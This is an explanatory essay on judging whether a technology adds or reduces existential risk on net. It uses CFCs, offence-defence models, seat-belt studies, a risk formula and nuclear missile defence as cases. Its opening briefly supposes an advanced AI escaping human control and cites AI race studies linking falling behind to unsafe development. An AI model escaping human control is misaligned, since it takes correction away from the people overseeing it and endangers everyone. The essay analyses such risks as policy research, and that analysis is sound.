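# How to judge whether a technology reduces or adds existential risk on net

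## The idea of favouring safer technologies over dangerous ones

Differential technology development is the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to technologies that increase it. Its supporters mostly worry about catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as an engineered pandemic or an advanced AI that escapes human control. They want vaccines developed before bioweapons, and reliable methods of controlling AI before very powerful AI. It is hard to tell which technologies reduce risk and which increase it, because a protective technology may also help attackers, give its owner too much power, or bring forward something more dangerous.

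People trying to choose a safer refrigerant made a mistake that they were slow to repair. Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on compounds such as ammonia, propane and sulfur dioxide, which could poison people or catch fire, according to Jacobsen's *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion*, a teaching text from the American Chemical Society. Thomas Midgley and his team at the manufacturer Frigidaire looked for a replacement and found the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), which its makers called Freon. The magazine Invention & Technology reports that in 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful of it on stage and blew out a candle. Production began that December, and the makers sold more than a million pounds of it in 1931, according to the reference publisher Salem Press.

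By the early 1970s the world was making nearly a million tons of CFCs a year. In 1974 the chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published a calculation in *Nature* that CFCs could deplete the ozone layer. CFCs are inert near the ground, which is largely why they were safe in a kitchen, but this also lets them drift over decades into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Each chlorine atom starts a chain reaction that destroys thousands of ozone molecules, and without the ozone layer animals and plants could not survive on land. Industry answered that the data were inconclusive and that refrigerators had no obvious alternative. In 1985, Jacobsen writes, British scientists reported a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica in September, and 56 countries agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production and use. Later revisions required a full phase-out.

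The replacement hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) spare the ozone layer but are very powerful greenhouse gases, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). A 2016 amendment now commits countries to cutting HFCs too. The ozone layer is recovering. The 2022 scientific assessment projected a return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, as summarised in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Emissions from chemical feedstocks, together with space debris, could still delay full recovery by up to a decade, according to research in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

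A technology adopted for safety can end up adding risk. CFCs passed the checks that Midgley's team made for toxicity and flammability, but caused harm in a way that no one was checking for. Replacing a dangerous product with a safer one can also work, even when a whole industry depends on the dangerous one.

### Terms

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would count, and so would a world dictatorship that no one could ever remove. A war that killed ten million people would not count if the survivors were free to rebuild.

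The net effect of a push for a technology (a grant, a law, a research programme) is the total change in existential risk it causes, compared with a baseline of what would have happened without it. If companies would have finished a vaccine in 2032 anyway, and a grant gets it finished in 2030, the grant's effect is two extra years of having the vaccine. Suppose a programme of virus research lowers the chance of an extinction-level pandemic by two in ten thousand through better vaccines, but raises it by three in ten thousand through laboratory accidents. Its net effect is an increase of one in ten thousand.

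State risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. The usual example is nuclear war. If the yearly chance of one were 0.1%, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Step risk comes once, during a transition such as the arrival of AI more capable than people. Waiting does not add to step risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare. But delay also prolongs exposure to state risks, so a technology that carries a step risk of its own may still be worth hurrying if it would end a large state risk.

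### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on human extinction. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes through the passage almost line by line. Bostrom started from pessimism about bans. In a world of many independent powers, he thought, no one could make a ban on a lucrative technology watertight. For ozone-destroying chemicals a leaky ban may be enough, but with self-replicating nanobots a single breach could be terminal. What people can influence, at least to some extent, is the speed and sequence of development. They should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology that meant vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors first, and biological weapons as late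 as possible. (Bostrom also put superintelligence on the list of things to hurry.)

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added the technological completion conjecture, which is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Scientists often use a version of this to argue that cutting funds for risky research is futile, since somebody else will do the work. Bostrom replied, in a passage quoted in the online compilation *Differential technological development*, that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. He also noted that researchers almost never use the futility argument against increases in their funding, although it applies to those too. His definition of differential technological development in *The Vulnerable World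 Hypothesis* (2019) singled out technologies that raise existential risk and included protection against natural hazards among the technologies to speed up.

Convergence Analysis, a research group, extends the idea beyond technology. It proposes the term "differential progress" for favouring any developments that reduce risk over those that increase it. These can include political changes such as the spread of democracy, if democracy does reduce risk.

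The most systematic academic treatment began as a preprint. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, look at a whole portfolio of technologies and ask how some of them change the risk from others. Their claims became more modest over time. The earliest version, *Differential technology development* (2022), offered a "principle" for responsible innovation. The revised preprint offers one lens among several, and no substitute for broader governance. The journal version, Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, drops the old name altogether. Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the preprint, fills in much of the detail in a book chapter (Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*). The scheme has four types of technology:

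- Risk-increasing technologies are the ones to delay or halt. Experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible are a candidate.
- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture reduces the emissions of a power plant that goes on burning fossil fuel.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the harm it does. Encryption that quantum computers cannot break would fit here.
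- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

CFCs came in as a substitute, so these labels are best read as predictions.

The case for the policy then rests on three premises:

1. The order in which technologies arrive affects the total risk.
2. People can foresee the effects of technologies well enough to know which order is better.
3. People can influence the timing.

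If all three hold for some pair of technologies, that is a reason to speed up the safer one or slow the more dangerous one. The strength of that reason depends on the downsides, since slowing a slightly risky technology may also deprive people of large benefits.

### Order

Sandberg supports the first premise with two imagined histories. Vaccines could have been developed before long-range sea voyages, and they could then have prevented the massive epidemics of the New World. If rocketry had come before nuclear weapons, some people might have been living beyond Earth by the time nuclear war became possible. Both histories are compatible with the completion conjecture, because every technology is still developed and only the order changes.

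The vaccine story assumes that the sailors would have shared their vaccine. Nielsen points out that withholding a vaccine from some group can turn it into a weapon, and invaders who were immune to smallpox reportedly spread the disease on purpose. A protective technology that comes first helps only if it reaches the people who need it. The period before a new defence is ready can also be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which a leading military power expects its rivals to develop strong defences and strikes while it still has the advantage. The paper still recommends favouring protective technologies, which seems right, but an estimate of a technology's net effect on risk should include this danger.

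The post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates three meanings of "slower". Delaying a dangerous technology by ten years doesn't change the order if the technology that protects against it is also delayed by ten years. Gradual arrival, in many small steps, has the separate benefit of giving people warnings while the stakes are still low.

### Foresight

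The best-known objection to the second premise is a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980, as Winickoff notes in a text for the OECD. When a technology is new, people can still change its course easily, but they don't know its effects. By the time they know the effects, companies and users have built around the technology and resist change. CFCs fit this pattern closely. Forty-four years passed between Midgley's candle demonstration and the paper in *Nature*, and by then anyone seeking change had to contend with a very large industry.

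But CFCs may be an unusually hard case. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does. A new kind of engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand, whereas scientists discovered how CFCs do harm and how car exhaust forms smog only after the products were already everywhere. Sandberg similarly says that foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell from the difference in energy scale alone that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than chemical ones, long before anyone built one. Foresight is also easier when a technology improves step by step or spreads slowly.

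Outside those conditions, people have a poor record of predicting a technology's effects. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his 1960s work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber.

We can learn hardly anything from the record on existential risks. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies three cases in which experts feared that research itself might cause an existential catastrophe: early gene-splicing, experiments to make lethal flu viruses transmissible, and new particle colliders. Gene-splicing and the colliders went ahead after expert reviews, and nothing terrible happened. We would see the same outcome if the reviews were sound, if they were nearly worthless but the danger was never there,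 or if humanity was lucky.

There are two decent replies to Collingridge, and one is to go slowly on purpose. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which society learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting, so restraint now preserves the option of stopping later if the evidence turns out bad. This works to the extent that waiting is informative. With CFCs, some of the crucial evidence came from use. The 1972 report that nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere was possible only because enough had been released to measure.

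The other reply is that people can act late. The first version of the Sandbrink preprint makes this point about technologies that have already spread widely, and the Montreal Protocol supports it. A good substitute weakens the resistance that Collingridge described, because people can keep using refrigerators. But late action is possible only if people survive the early harm. The treaty came about thirteen years after the first warning about ozone loss, whereas a technology whose first large accident wiped out humanity would leave no time to respond.

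### Is "defensive" a stable category?

Nielsen also thinks that informed people often disagree about whether a technology is defensive, and that each side tends to find its own answer obvious. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is a means of devastating another country, but it also deters that country from attacking. His best-known example, the missile shield, is meant for defence but can weaken deterrence. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to influence what people think. In 2019 Bostrom warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others regard geoengineering as protection against climate change. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default.

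Some objections to favouring safer technologies are less serious than they look. Nielsen himself thinks that vaccines are clearly protective, and that many existing technologies, such as improvements in aircraft safety, are fairly easy to classify. Sandberg thinks people often disagree about whether a technology is good on balance, but less often about what would make it safer. He recommends the approach mainly for simple technologies that act directly on the problem, and expects it to work badly for general-purpose ones, which have many effects, some good and some bad.

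That concession matters because AI and much of biotechnology are general-purpose. The second premise still holds in a narrower form, since one can often judge a particular actor's push for a technology in a particular situation, even without being able to classify the technology in the abstract. Whether a second-strike force is stabilising or frightening, for example, may depend on how cautious the government that controls it is. These judgements also go out of date, and Nielsen advises re-evaluating regularly and getting independent assessments from people with different backgrounds.

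### Influence

Slowing a technology down is the harder part of the third premise. Sandberg reviews many attempted bans, from margarine to blinding lasers, and concludes that none worked completely. Bans work best when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one body can impose the ban and enforce it. They fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and have strong reasons to. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, say that delay may be difficult unless a single developer, or a small group of coordinating developers, leads the field.

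Nielsen still thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans. An imperfect ban can be useful, just as locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. He suspects that public opposition has held back some kinds of nuclear technology for a long time simply by making them expensive to develop.

Efforts to speed up technologies have a better record. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, though Sandberg warns against generalising from projects that took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. He prefers the evidence from low-emission energy, which is also the leading example in the Sandbrink papers. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped. After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, a module costs 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its original price.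 Lower prices increase sales, which brings the next doubling sooner, so support in the early years, when solar power could not compete, had a disproportionately large effect.

This is good evidence that people can sometimes foresee which technology is safer and get it to arrive earlier. But the conditions were favourable, because scientists had known for more than a century how carbon dioxide warms the planet, and solar panels have little use as weapons.

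Markets sometimes favour safer technologies without a deliberate push. Nielsen observes that they do so when the customer bears the danger immediately and visibly, as with early jet airliners and the switch from ammonia to CFCs as refrigerants. They do badly when the harm is delayed or spread over everyone. Manufacturers replaced ammonia on their own initiative, for example, but it took a treaty to replace CFCs. Existential risks are about as delayed and widely shared as harms can be, so a deliberate push is likely to add most there.

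Sandberg gives a further reason to prefer acceleration, which is that a protective project needs only one willing funder, even if all the others mistakenly decline. Restraint, by contrast, fails if a single actor releases something harmful. If each of *n* independent actors has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that somebody releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or 88% for twenty actors and a 10% error rate. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. But one funder is also enough to advance a harmful technology mistaken for a protective one, so the argument for acceleration depends on how well funders can foresee a technology's effects.

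### Who gains power

Nielsen has another objection, which would hold even if all three premises were true. The policy assumes that "the cure for technology is more technology", so it moves power from everyone else to the people who build and understand technology. He thinks this feature of the policy is underexamined, and that calls for almost unrestricted technical progress share it.

The usual reply is to consider a wider range of options. When Sandbrink and colleagues announced their preprint, they saw merit in defining technology to include methods and the design of institutions, and "differential progress" is broader still. A wider range helps with what gets funded but does less about who decides, since someone still has to classify the options, usually an expert or a wealthy donor.

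Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a version of the policy that counts concentrated power among the dangers. His 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* calls it "d/acc", short for defensive or decentralised acceleration, and adds the requirement that protection should not rely on central control. Better air filters or encryption in everyone's hands would meet this requirement, but a surveillance system run by one government would not, even if it caught every would-be bioterrorist. His January 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, keeps the requirement but also considers a way for the world to cut its AI computing power sharply for a year or two if legal liability proves too weak.

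*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic that defensive acceleration (d/acc) would make light regulation of AI sufficient, because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. If there were ten such domains, and the defences in each had an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be about 60%. This is a strong reason not to rely on d/acc alone, but a much weaker reason not to build any one of the ten defences, and the paper accepts that some defences may avert some risks.

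## Seven questions and a formula for the net effect

A funder deciding whether to back a protective technology needs to know how this grant, made now, would change the total risk. Seven questions cover most of what can go right or wrong, and most of the answers fit into a short formula.

### 1. Baseline: what does this push change, and how much sooner?

Funders who ignore the baseline take credit for progress that was coming anyway. Some inventions come from several inventors at about the same time, because the preconditions are in place and many people want the result. One more grant changes little there. Other inventions are what Sandberg calls "sleeping beauties", which people know about for a long time before anyone makes the effort to build them. His example is the semaphore system for sending messages over long distances. A modest push might bring a sleeping beauty forward by decades.

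The same test applies to harm. Suppose a project's findings would help someone build a biological weapon, but three other laboratories will publish the same findings within six months. The project then brings the danger forward by six months at most. That doesn't excuse it, since six months can matter. If the findings also have protective uses, the project brings those forward by at most six months too.

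### 2. Benefit: which risk falls, by how much, and is the technology used in time?

The benefit is the existential risk that the protection removes if it works. Risks differ so much in size that the answer to this question can decide the matter alone. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. These are one person's judgements, but if they are roughly right, a perfect asteroid defence would remove less risk than a vaccine programme that cut the risk from engineered pandemics by one part in 10,000.

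The protection also has to be in use before the danger arrives. Sandberg expects fully developed quantum computers to crack nearly all of today's encryption, and cryptographers are already working on systems that would withstand them. Those systems will protect a bank's secrets only if the bank switches to them before such computers arrive.

### 3. Partial success: what does the work yield if it stops halfway?

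Protective work may be left unfinished because money runs out or a problem turns out to be too hard, and half of the work often gives much less than half of the protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, imagine a country that builds a wall along its border. An attacker can go through any gap, so a wall along the whole border is far more than twice as good as a wall along half of it. France, for example, did not extend the Maginot Line's fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany planned its 1940 attack to take advantage of that.

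Partial defences are sometimes still worth buying. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can pay to find and repair flaws in a system. If the defender invests enough, the attacker gives up. Paying for full deterrence is best if either finding or repairing flaws is cheap. If both are expensive, it may be best to spend nothing extra. At intermediate costs, some extra spending is worthwhile even though the attacks continue.

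Stopping halfway can also be worse than never starting. If a laboratory makes a dangerous virus to design a vaccine and then loses its funding, the world has the virus but no vaccine.

### 4. Hostile use or abuse: does it help attackers, or whoever controls it, more than those it protects?

Whoever controls a protective technology can use it against the people it is meant to protect. East Germany's government called the Berlin Wall a defence against fascists and used it to stop its own citizens from leaving. Outside attackers may benefit too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting software flaws may help criminals find and exploit them.

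The offence-defence balance measures how easy attacking is compared with defending. Political scientists often express it as a ratio. If an invader has to spend $3 million to defeat a country that has spent $1 million on its defence, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that using a single ratio assumes it stays constant, so that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. They found that the ratio often changes as both sides spend more.

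Their simplest model concerns software. A program has *N* flaws that nobody has found yet. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. With attacker effort *A* and defender effort *D*, the expected number of usable flaws is:

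min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws that the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender misses. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
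| 4 | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Suppose a new tool doubles the number of software flaws that an attacker and a defender can each find. If each could find 2 before, the tool helps the attacker, whose usable flaws rise from 1.6 to 2.4. If each could find 5, it leaves the attacker with no usable flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

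Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker needs a large local advantage to break through a defended line, by an old rule of thumb three to one. When both armies are small, the attacker can get that advantage by massing troops at one weakly held point. But only so many troops can fight effectively in one place, so a large enough defending army can hold every point at close to that limit. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign to make the Germans spread their forces over many possible landing sites. The landings were still a struggle, and the troops on Sword Beach were already getting in each other's way. They think that with much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended all the plausible sites more comfortably.

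Four conditions are together enough to produce the pattern:

- A fully defended point is safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find a gap.
- One gap is enough for the attack to achieve something, and with no gaps it achieves almost nothing.

Missiles fired at a warship probably fail the second condition. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits. On average, two missiles out of ten would hit the ship, and twenty out of a hundred. More interceptors per missile would help, but the ship can't fire them densely enough to block every missile because they would interfere with one another. Growth on both sides therefore favours the attacker at every scale.

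The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, whereas real defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. It assumes, too, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both used the same highly optimised tools, they might find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. Defenders also differ, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) separates leading technology companies, which take heavy investment in security for granted, from organisations that trail behind them. The same tool could make the leading companies safer and the other organisations less safe.

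Some writers doubt that the balance is a property of technologies. *You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* argues that strategy and geopolitics largely determine what a given balance leads to, although it finds some defensive projects very promising if done carefully. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that the term can refer to the incentive to attack, the relative cost, the amount of damage and several other things. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push it towards defence either way. The right test of an intervention is whether it moves the balance in that direction. A grant can be worth making even in a field where attackers will stay ahead, provided that it narrows their lead.

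### 5. Spillover and timing: does it bring a dangerous technology forward?

Spillover happens when knowledge or tools from one line of work speed up another, more dangerous one. For example, Ufimtsev's published work on radar reflections was later used in the American stealth bomber. Spillover matters even when the dangerous technology would have arrived anyway, because people have less time to prepare for it.

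But an earlier arrival also cuts short any state risks that the technology would end. McAleese roughly compared the two effects for superintelligent AI. He guessed that such an AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would take about 50 years to bring that chance close to zero. On these guesses, each year of preparation lowers the step risk by about 1 percentage point. He compared this with the yearly state risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural causes, which Ord's estimates put at about 0.003 percentage points in total, some 300 times less.

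On those figures, haste adds far more risk than it removes. But McAleese notes that they leave out the step risks from other future technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers besides AI add up to about 8% this century, or 0.08 points a year if spread evenly. If a well-behaved superintelligence would prevent all of that risk, the case for delay is weaker. The 1-point figure is also an average over fifty years. McAleese writes that early research might achieve more because the easy problems come first, but late research might achieve more because researchers know by then what kind of AI they are dealing with. A particular year of delay could therefore reduce risk by well over or well under 1 point.

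*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) addresses a similar question about science as a whole. A programme that sped up all scientific progress by a year would have to cut the annual risk of extinction by about 2% of its existing level to avoid increasing extinction risk overall.

### 6. Behavioural response: how do users and rivals react?

People who feel safer may take more risks, which can offset some of the benefit of a protection. The best-known study of this effect is about cars. In the 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be about 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the actual death rate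 with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no reduction. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. He argued that drivers were less careful because they had less to fear from a crash.

Most later studies of safety rules found a smaller response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some evidence of a response, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the response was large enough to matter but could not estimate it precisely. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belts save lives, though fewer than the US government estimated, and found no significant sign that belted drivers were more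 reckless.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated that analysis with 22 more years of data. Where police may stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt, the laws go with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belts made drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, and the main estimates show no such increase. (Several alternative calculations, mostly ones that give populous states more weight, do show one.)

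The evidence on airbags and antilock brakes looks more favourable to Peltzman, but it is weak. In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, of whom about 270 switched to a car with airbags and about as many to one with antilock brakes. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy these devices, so a simple comparison would have made the devices look more effective than they were. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and they concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. However, they had no data on speed. Only 16 of the accidents in their sample involved an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

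Peltzman now calls his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work", as he told Chicago Booth Review in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He stands by the theory and says his critics accept it too and dispute only the size of the response, which seems a fair summary. Drivers probably offset a modest share of the benefit of seat belts by driving less carefully. The share may be much larger where people gain a lot from taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of casualties about the same on average.

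The harm from the response can even exceed the benefit. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* models a circumcision programme that would prevent 11,200 HIV infections over twenty years, since circumcision partially protects men. If all men with some form of foreskin cut, including traditional cuts, then used condoms 10% less, there would be 4,120 more infections than with no programme, so the drop in condom use would offset about 137% of the benefit.

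Rivals, like users, react to a technology. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked unsafe choices to falling behind in a two-player technology race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats underinvestment in safety as a familiar effect of competition. A safety project that puts one company ahead may therefore make its competitors less careful.

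### 7. Reversibility: can a wrong judgement be undone?

A push is reversible if people can stop it and undo its effects after learning that it was a mistake. Since people often misjudge technologies, reversibility can matter as much as the best estimate of the benefit. For example, researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, so that nobody has to catch and inject each animal. If such a vaccine turned out to have a dangerous fault, it would keep spreading, whereas doctors can stop using an ordinary vaccine. Sandberg suggests looking for delivery methods that don't rely on a virus, or at least modifications that the animals' offspring don't inherit.

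Engineers can sometimes make a technology's effects reversible. The Safe Genes programme, run by the US military research agency DARPA, has looked for ways to block gene editing and clean up "spills" of modified organisms. Concentrated power is harder to reverse, because if a technology gives one group a permanent hold on government, nobody else will be able to correct the mistake.

### The formula

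The formula below is a home-made simplification, not a result from the literature. It adds up the expected harm from spillover and subtracts the expected benefit of the protection:

change in risk = *q* · *d* · (*c* − *x*) − *p* · [(1 − *r*) · *B* − *M*]

A positive result means that the push adds existential risk on net. The symbols are:

- *p*: the chance that the push makes the protection work in time when it otherwise would not
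- *B*: the risk that the protection removes, in percentage points
- *r*: the share of *B* that people give back through their behavioural response
- *M*: the risk that misuse adds, in percentage points
- *q*: the chance of spillover
- *d*: the number of years by which spillover advances a dangerous technology
- *c*: the step risk that each lost year of preparation adds, in percentage points
- *x*: the state risk that each year of earlier arrival avoids, in percentage points

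The variables *p*, *q* and *d* measure only what the push changes relative to the baseline. If a protection has a 90% chance of working in time without the push and a 95% chance with it, then *p* is 0.05.

*x* depends on what the dangerous technology would do if the transition went well. It is positive for an AI that would prevent nuclear war. It is negative for a weapon that ends no other danger and threatens people for as long as it exists, so the weapon's earlier arrival does harm beyond the lost preparation.

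### A worked example

For example, a project might have a 10% chance of making a protection work in time. The protection would remove 1 percentage point of risk, but users and rivals would undo 30% of that reduction, and misuse would add 0.2 points. The expected benefit is 0.1 × (0.7 × 1 − 0.2) = 0.05 points.

The project also has a 50% chance of bringing a dangerous technology forward by three months, or 0.25 years. Each lost year of preparation adds 0.5 points of risk, and each year of earlier arrival avoids 0.1 points. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.05 points, which exactly cancels the benefit. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them decide whether the project is worth doing:

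| Values | Harm from spillover | Benefit of protection | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| *p* = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| *d* = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| *r* = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| *c* = 1, *x* = 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.05 | +0.07 |

The project reduces risk by 0.05 points on net if its chance of success doubles, but increases it by the same amount if the advance doubles from three months to six. If people give back 80% of the benefit, misuse cancels the other 20%, so the protection achieves nothing even when it works. The last row uses McAleese's figures for AI, under which the project would need about a 25% chance of success to break even.

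McAleese accepted errors of up to a factor of ten in his own estimates because the risks he was comparing differed by a factor of hundreds. Here the two sides are close, so an error of a factor of two in any of several numbers gives the wrong answer. The formula is therefore most useful when one side is much larger than the other. In a close case, it can still show which number is most worth investigating.

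### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats its terms as independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or tense. Misuse would add nothing in a calm world and 0.4 points in a tense one, which averages to the 0.2 in the example. Suppose also that governments adopt the protection only when frightened, so *p* is 0 in the calm world and 0.2 in the tense one, which averages to 0.1. The averages are the same as before, but now the protection works only where misuse is worst. The expected benefit falls from 0.05 to 0.03 points, and the project adds risk on net. The chances of success and of spillover may also rise together, since the same talented researchers and funding can produce both.

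The formula also leaves out reversibility. Suppose two projects are each equally likely to add 0.05 points of risk or to remove 0.05, so both come out at zero. If people can cancel the first as soon as they see that it is harmful, it reduces risk by 0.025 points on average, because only the good outcome remains. The second can't be cancelled, so its expected effect is still zero. The first project's advantage shrinks if people discover the harm late or if cancelling leaves some of it in place.

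A single value of *p* can't represent partial success. One way to include it is to list the stages at which the work might stop, estimate the benefit and the misuse at each, and add them up, weighted by the probability of stopping there. Work that stops after a laboratory has made the virus would then count as pure harm.

Finally, some harmful technologies are needed to build their own cure. The formula counts any speeding up of a dangerous technology as lost preparation, but if the cure depends on that technology, serious preparation may not be able to start until it exists. Delaying the technology would then also delay the cure, and *c* would be much smaller than it looks. Once the technology has arrived, slowing further work on it could add risk, because that work may be the only way to reach the cure.

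## Missile defence and locks on nuclear weapons

Missile defence uses radars, satellites and interceptors to destroy an enemy's missiles or warheads in flight. A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops people from using a country's own warheads without permission. Both are meant to protect people from nuclear weapons, but only missile defence gives a rival much reason to respond.

### How a shield can make war more likely

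Deterrence between large nuclear powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If each government expects devastating retaliation, neither gains by striking first. Missile defence weakens that expectation most after a first strike, when the victim has few missiles left to fire.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and that a surprise attack by A would destroy 90% of B's, leaving B with 100 to retaliate. Now A builds a shield that can stop 80 warheads. If B attacks first with all its warheads, 920 still get through. If A attacks first, only 20 of B's remaining 100 do. The shield is therefore far more useful to A against retaliation for its own first strike than against a first strike by B.

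B's government can do this arithmetic too. It might respond in several ways:

- It can build more warheads. Since only one in ten would survive, B needs 800 more to offset 80 interceptors.
- It can move warheads to submarines or mobile launchers, which are harder to destroy. B then needs fewer extra warheads, unless A's satellites and sensors can find them.
- It can plan to launch as soon as its radars report an attack, which raises the danger from a false alarm.
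- In a crisis, if it thinks A is about to strike, it can strike first while it still has all its warheads.

If B builds the 800 warheads, 180 survive A's first strike and 100 get through, the same number as before A built the shield. But if B attacks first, 1,720 get through instead of 1,000, so the worst possible war is worse than it was without the shield.

All of this could happen even if the shield doesn't work, because B's planners must allow for the chance that it does. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) says the strategic consequences of a new American shield are unclear because they depend on how an adversary perceives it (quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*). The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a shield would tempt its owner to strike first. A government would have to be willing to accept 20 nuclear explosions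 on its territory and trust an untested shield to allow no more than that. The historical evidence for a build-up is stronger.

### From Moscow's interceptors to Golden Dome

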